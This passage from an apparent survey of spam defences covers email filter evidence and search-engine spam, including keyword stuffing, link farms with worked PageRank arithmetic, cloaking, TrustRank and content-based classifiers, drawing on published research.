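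Kanich and colleagues' test accounts show how hard it is to tell from the outside whether a service blocked spam because of its sender or its content. Of the pharmacy spam sent to these accounts, about 68 messages per million reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 per million at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam during the connection, which suggests that it relied on the sender's address. Gmail accepted much more and then moved it to the spam folder, which it could have done based on either the sender or the content.

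Cormack warned in his review that people held many unsubstantiated beliefs about which filtering techniques worked. The claim that evidence about the sender kept more spam out of inboxes than text classifiers did is still unsubstantiated. Blocklists let servers refuse a great deal of spam with little processing, and authentication solved a problem that no text classifier could, but neither fact shows which approach stopped more spam.

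Recent figures don't settle the question either. Google's RETVec test measured only one part of Gmail's filter, and Teesside University's test used only a few emails, which lacked the history of a real campaign. Counts of total spam are even less informative, because a server that refuses a connection can't count the messages it would have received.

A provider could get better evidence by switching off each kind of signal for randomly chosen accounts. Suppose 1,000 spam messages arrive for each group, with these invented results.

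| Evidence the filter uses | Spams that reach the inbox |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Sender only | 100 |
| Text only | 50 |
| Both | 10 |

Used alone, sender evidence stops 900 spams, but added to a text classifier it stops only 40 more, because the two mostly catch the same messages. A fair division of credit would average what each method stops when added first and when added second, which gives sender evidence 470 spams and text 520. The provider would also have to compare how much legitimate mail each method lost and how much computing it needed.

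Biggio and colleagues' SpamAssassin test on image spam had a similar design. Word statistics helped more than network checks in that test, but it covered only one kind of spam and one filter, and the result may be partly due to the training mail.

A provider's experiment would need separate reputation records for each group of accounts. Otherwise the accounts filtered only by sender evidence would still benefit from the text classifier's results on other people's mail. A small trial also couldn't show what would happen if a provider stopped using one kind of evidence altogether, because spammers have no reason to change their methods for a few thousand accounts.

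## Keeping spam out of search results

Search engines rank a page partly by its words and partly by which other pages link to it, much as email providers consider both a message's text and its source. In the 2000s, people manipulated both the words and the links. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) defines web spamming as any deliberate action meant to make a page seem more relevant or important than it is. This definition includes much of what search engine optimizers, who help sites rank higher, consider legitimate.

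An estimate based on three hand-checked samples put spam at 10 to 15 percent of the web's content. In two of the samples, 6.9 and 8.1 percent of pages were spam. In the third, 18 percent of sites were spam, but that sample deliberately included many prominent sites.

Spammers manipulated search results to make money. *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey by Castillo and Davison (2011), cites a 2005 estimate that a spammer earned about $6 for each sale of Viagra and $20 to $40 for each new member of a pornographic site. Because so few visitors bought anything, a spammer needed millions of page views, and searchers seldom look past the first few results.

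### Stuffing pages with words

A simple way to rank pages is to add up a score for each word of the query:

score = Σ TF(t) × IDF(t)

TF(t) is the share of the page's words that are t, and IDF(t) is higher for words that occur on fewer pages. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words, so TF is 0.2. The word occurs on 4 of 40 pages, so IDF is 10 and the score, their product, is 2. If the page's author adds "apple" ten more times, it makes up 16 of 40 words and the score doubles to 4.

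Spammers repeated a few words to rank high for one query, or dumped entire dictionaries onto a page to match many queries. Dumping worked best for rare words, because few legitimate pages contained them. To disguise the repetition, spammers scattered their words through copied news articles or stitched together sentences from several sources. They also put spam words in titles, web addresses and the keyword tags that browsers don't display. Spammers used these tags so heavily that search engines gave them little weight or ignored them.

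Search engines also treated the clickable words of a link as a description of the page it led to, so outsiders could make a page rank for words it didn't contain. During the 2004 US presidential election, bloggers used this to make George W. Bush's home page the first result for "miserable failure".

### What a link farm adds

PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, relies on evidence that a page's author does not fully control. A page scores highly if other high-scoring pages link to it:

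r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page q that links to p. ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. At that value, each page passes on 85 percent of its score, divided equally among its links. Every page also receives the fixed amount (1 − α)/N, even if no page links to it.

A link farm is a group of pages that someone links together to raise the rank of some of them. It exploits the fixed amount. Call that amount 1, and suppose a spammer creates ten pages that link only to a target page. Each passes on 0.85, so the target scores 1 + 10 × 0.85 = 9.5. If the target links back to all ten, the score circulates. With T for the target's score, each of the ten pages scores 1 + 0.085T, and

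T = 1 + 8.5 × (1 + 0.085T) = 9.5 + 0.7225T

so T = 9.5/0.2775, or about 34.2.

| Links | Target's score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Ten pages link to the target | 9.5 |
| The target also links back to them | 34.2 |
| The same, plus a link from a blog that scores 200 and has 50 links | 46.5 |
| 1,000 pages instead of ten, with no link from the blog | 3,067 |

An average page scores about 6.7 on this scale, so even the ten-page farm lifts its target to five times the average. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list this arrangement among the best possible. Links within a group can multiply the group's total score by at most 1/(1 − α), or 6.7, and this farm reaches that limit. To raise the score further, the spammer needs more pages or links from outside.

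A spammer can create pages for almost nothing but must pay a few dollars for each domain name. A search engine can therefore treat all the pages in one domain as a single page, so that links between them don't improve their ranking. Without such measures, link farms could reach the top of the rankings. Castillo and Davison describe a study that ranked 100 million pages by PageRank and found that 11 of the top 20 owed their position to manipulated links.

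### Borrowed links, fake blogs and cloaking

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina divide spammers' methods into boosting, which raises a page's rank, and hiding, which conceals the boosting. Spammers can boost a page with links from sites they don't own in several ways:

- posting comments that contain links on blogs and message boards
- buying expired domain names that other sites still link to
- getting past the editors of web directories
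- publishing something useful, such as copies of software manuals, so that people link to it, and adding hidden links from there to the spam.

In 2005, the main blogging services and search engines introduced "nofollow", a label for links that search engines should not count. Many blogs now add it to every link in a comment. Comment spam continued, and in April 2010 two companies that filtered comments classified 83 and 90 percent of them as spam. Castillo and Davison knew of no public study of whether the label had helped. Filters built for email could also catch comment spam. In one collection of about 6,000 comments, the email filter DSPAM missed less than 0.5 percent of the spam and blocked about 1 percent of the legitimate comments.

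Spammers also created entire fake blogs. Blogging software sends a short notice when a blog has new content, and about 75 percent of the notices in a collection from November 2006 came from fake blogs. Many of these blogs could be recognized by their timing. Notices from real Italian blogs rose and fell with the time of day, while some fake blogs published at exact intervals, such as every three hours.

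The simplest hiding method is white text on a white background, which spammers also used in email. In cloaking, a web server checks whether a visitor is a search engine's crawler, the program that collects pages, and sends the crawler a different page from the one people see. The server can recognize a crawler by its IP address or the name in its request. Redirection has a similar effect because the crawler stores one page, while a script immediately sends human visitors to another.

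A search engine can detect cloaking by downloading a page once as a crawler and once as an ordinary browser. If the copies differ, it downloads both again, because pages on news sites and shops change constantly and the difference may only be an update. If the two crawler copies match and the two browser copies match, but the crawler copies differ from the browser copies, the server is cloaking. Doing this for every page would take too many downloads, so a search engine can check only suspicious ones. Some cloaking is harmless, such as sending crawlers a copy without advertisements.

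### Spreading trust from checked sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, started from the observation that good pages seldom link to spam, although spam often links to good pages. Their method changes one term of the PageRank formula:

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

Only sites that a person has checked and approved, called seeds, receive the fixed amount. With 178 seeds, d(p) is 1/178 for each seed and 0 for every other site. A link farm with no links from outside now scores zero, whatever its size. If a trusted blog links to the farm's target page and passes on an amount E, and the target links back to the farm, the target scores E/0.2775, or about 3.6E. The farm can still multiply the trust it receives, but the multiple is the same for a farm of ten pages as for one of 1,000.

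The researchers used the AltaVista search engine's index from August 2003, which covered 31 million sites. To find useful seeds, they ranked sites by how many others their links led to. Many of the top sites were spammers' copies of a large web directory, so the researchers removed every site that no major directory listed. They then checked 1,250 sites by hand and kept 178 that had a clearly identifiable organization behind them.

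For the test, they sorted all the sites by PageRank into 20 groups with equal total scores and picked 50 sites from each. Of the 748 sites they could use, 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20 percent of the second-highest PageRank group and about half of the ninth and tenth. When they sorted the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam.

TrustRank helped much less further down the ranking. Across its top ten groups, 86 percent of the sampled sites were good, compared with 82 percent of the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55 percent of the good sites. More than a third of all sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. Gyöngyi judged the test sites himself because the researchers could not find an expert at a search company with time to do it.

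TrustRank also favors subjects with many well-connected sites. *Topical TrustRank* (2006) describes a version that computes trust separately for each subject. This version reduced spam among the top-ranked sites by up to 43.1 percent compared with the original.

### Statistical signs of spam

Most spammers generated their pages with software, which left patterns. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) found that extreme values in the links, content and rate of change of web pages were very often caused by spam. The signs included sites whose pages all had nearly the same number of words, large groups of near-identical pages, and sites whose text changed almost completely every week.

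In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (2006), Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues built a classifier from signs of spam in a page's content, such as long titles and repetition. They labeled 17,168 English pages from Microsoft's search engine by hand and found that 2,364 (13.8 percent) were spam. Most pages with titles of 24 words or more were spam, but only 1.2 percent of pages had titles that long. Repetitive pages shrink more when compressed. A typical page shrank to about half its size, and 70 percent of the pages that shrank to a quarter or less were spam.

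No single sign was good enough to identify spam on its own. Compressibility, the best one, found 27.9 percent of the spam and misclassified 12 percent of all pages. The researchers therefore combined the signs in decision trees, which classify a page through a series of yes-or-no tests. They trained ten trees in turn, each time giving more weight to pages that the earlier trees had misclassified, and combined the trees' votes to classify each page.

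Together the trees caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages (86.2 percent) and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 others (1.3 percent). That false positive rate is more than four times the rate of Cormack's best email filter at TREC in 2007, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The test used random cross-validation, so pages from one site could appear in both the training and the test data. Castillo and Davison warn that this can affect the results.

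### Neighbors, workshops and shared data

Links can also help a classifier directly, because sites that link to each other tend to be either all spam or all legitimate. In 2007, Castillo and other researchers used this in a method called stacked graphical learning:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the content and links of labeled sites, and use it to predict how likely each site is to be spam.
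2. For each site, average the predictions for its neighbors.
3. Add this average as a new feature and train the classifier again.
4. Repeat until accuracy stops improving.

Suppose the first classifier gives a shop's site a 50 percent chance of being spam. The second classifier will probably label the shop spam if its neighbors average 90 percent, but probably not if they average 5 percent. This method worked better than averaging the neighbors' predictions, or dividing the sites into clusters and giving every site in a cluster the same label. A later classifier, WITCH, also took account of a link's direction. During training, it was penalized heavily for predicting that a legitimate site linked to a spam site, but only lightly for predicting that a spam site linked to a legitimate one, since spammers can link to any site.

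The 2007 experiment used WEBSPAM-UK, a public collection of .uk sites labeled by people. It gave researchers a common test, as the TREC collections had for email. Two Web Spam Challenges used such data to compare classifiers. Erdélyi and colleagues report in *Classification Power of Web Features* that the 2007 challenge used both the F-measure and the area under the ROC curve, while the 2008 challenge used only the latter. The labels were less certain than those for email. Agreement between people who labeled web spam was only 0.45 in one study and 0.56 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

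Much of this research appeared at the workshops on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web (AIRWeb), which began in 2005. The first program included the taxonomy, a study of how different link farms raise PageRank, and an analysis of the factors that search engines use. Davison, Najork and Converse (2006) chaired the 2006 workshop, whose committee included people from Google, Yahoo and Microsoft.

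Wang, Irani and Pu (2012), in *Evolutionary Study of Web Spam*, built another collection by following links in 6.3 million spam emails from 2010 and keeping about 330,000 pages. Gathering examples this way takes little effort, but the spammers were already bringing visitors to these pages by email and may not have tried to make them rank in search results. A classifier trained on them could learn to recognize fraudulent shops and still miss pages built to deceive a search engine.

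### How the contest differs from email

An email spammer often has to guess whether a message reached the inbox, but anyone can look up where a page ranks. A change in rank can also show partial progress from almost any starting point, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacker could see a single word's effect only near the filter's threshold. But the feedback is slow, because the search engine has to collect the page again, and noisy, because competitors change their pages too. Spammers also don't know which features a search engine uses, so according to Castillo and Davison, their best strategy is to manipulate every feature they suspect it uses.

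Besides avoiding detection, a search spammer has to make a page rank highly. People may read a bland email with a link if it gets past the filter, but a bland page ranks too low for almost anyone to see. The spammer needs extreme values for the features that raise rank, and those values can give the page away. In the "apple" example, deleting the ten extra repetitions would make the page less suspicious but also halve its score. Search spammers also compete with each other for a few places, whereas one spam message in an inbox doesn't keep out the next.

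A search engine can rank a suspicious page lower instead of removing it, and can examine the page again later because it stays online. An email filter usually has to decide once, soon after the message arrives. But a recipient can retrieve a legitimate message from the spam folder, while a searcher doesn't know which pages are missing. In 2006, Google temporarily removed the carmaker BMW's German site for using deceptive redirects. The site returned to the results fairly quickly, but Castillo and Davison write that recovery is difficult and slow for most sites.

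Email providers and search engines both try to base their defenses on things that are expensive to replace, such as domains and IP addresses. Email providers keep records of them, and some search engine methods limit the influence of each one. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* cautions that this only partly makes up for the lack of a central authority on reputation. Spammers can also poison both kinds of system. When search engines began to learn from clicks, spammers could use programs to click on their own results, much as they used hijacked email accounts to vote "not spam".

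### Search spam since 2011

In February 2011, Google's Panda update began demoting sites with thin or copied content, and in April 2012 its Penguin update began demoting pages that relied on stuffed keywords and artificial links. Spammers could still target queries with little competition, as they had once done by dumping dictionaries onto their pages. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2016) studied campaigns that rented cheap, fast cloud hosting for pages aimed at long, unusual queries.

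Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means mass-producing pages mainly to rank higher, whether people or programs write them. Some search tools now use AI to write an answer from the pages they find, so spammers have a reason to get their text into the answer as well as their page into the results. They can check whether this worked by asking the tool the question themselves.
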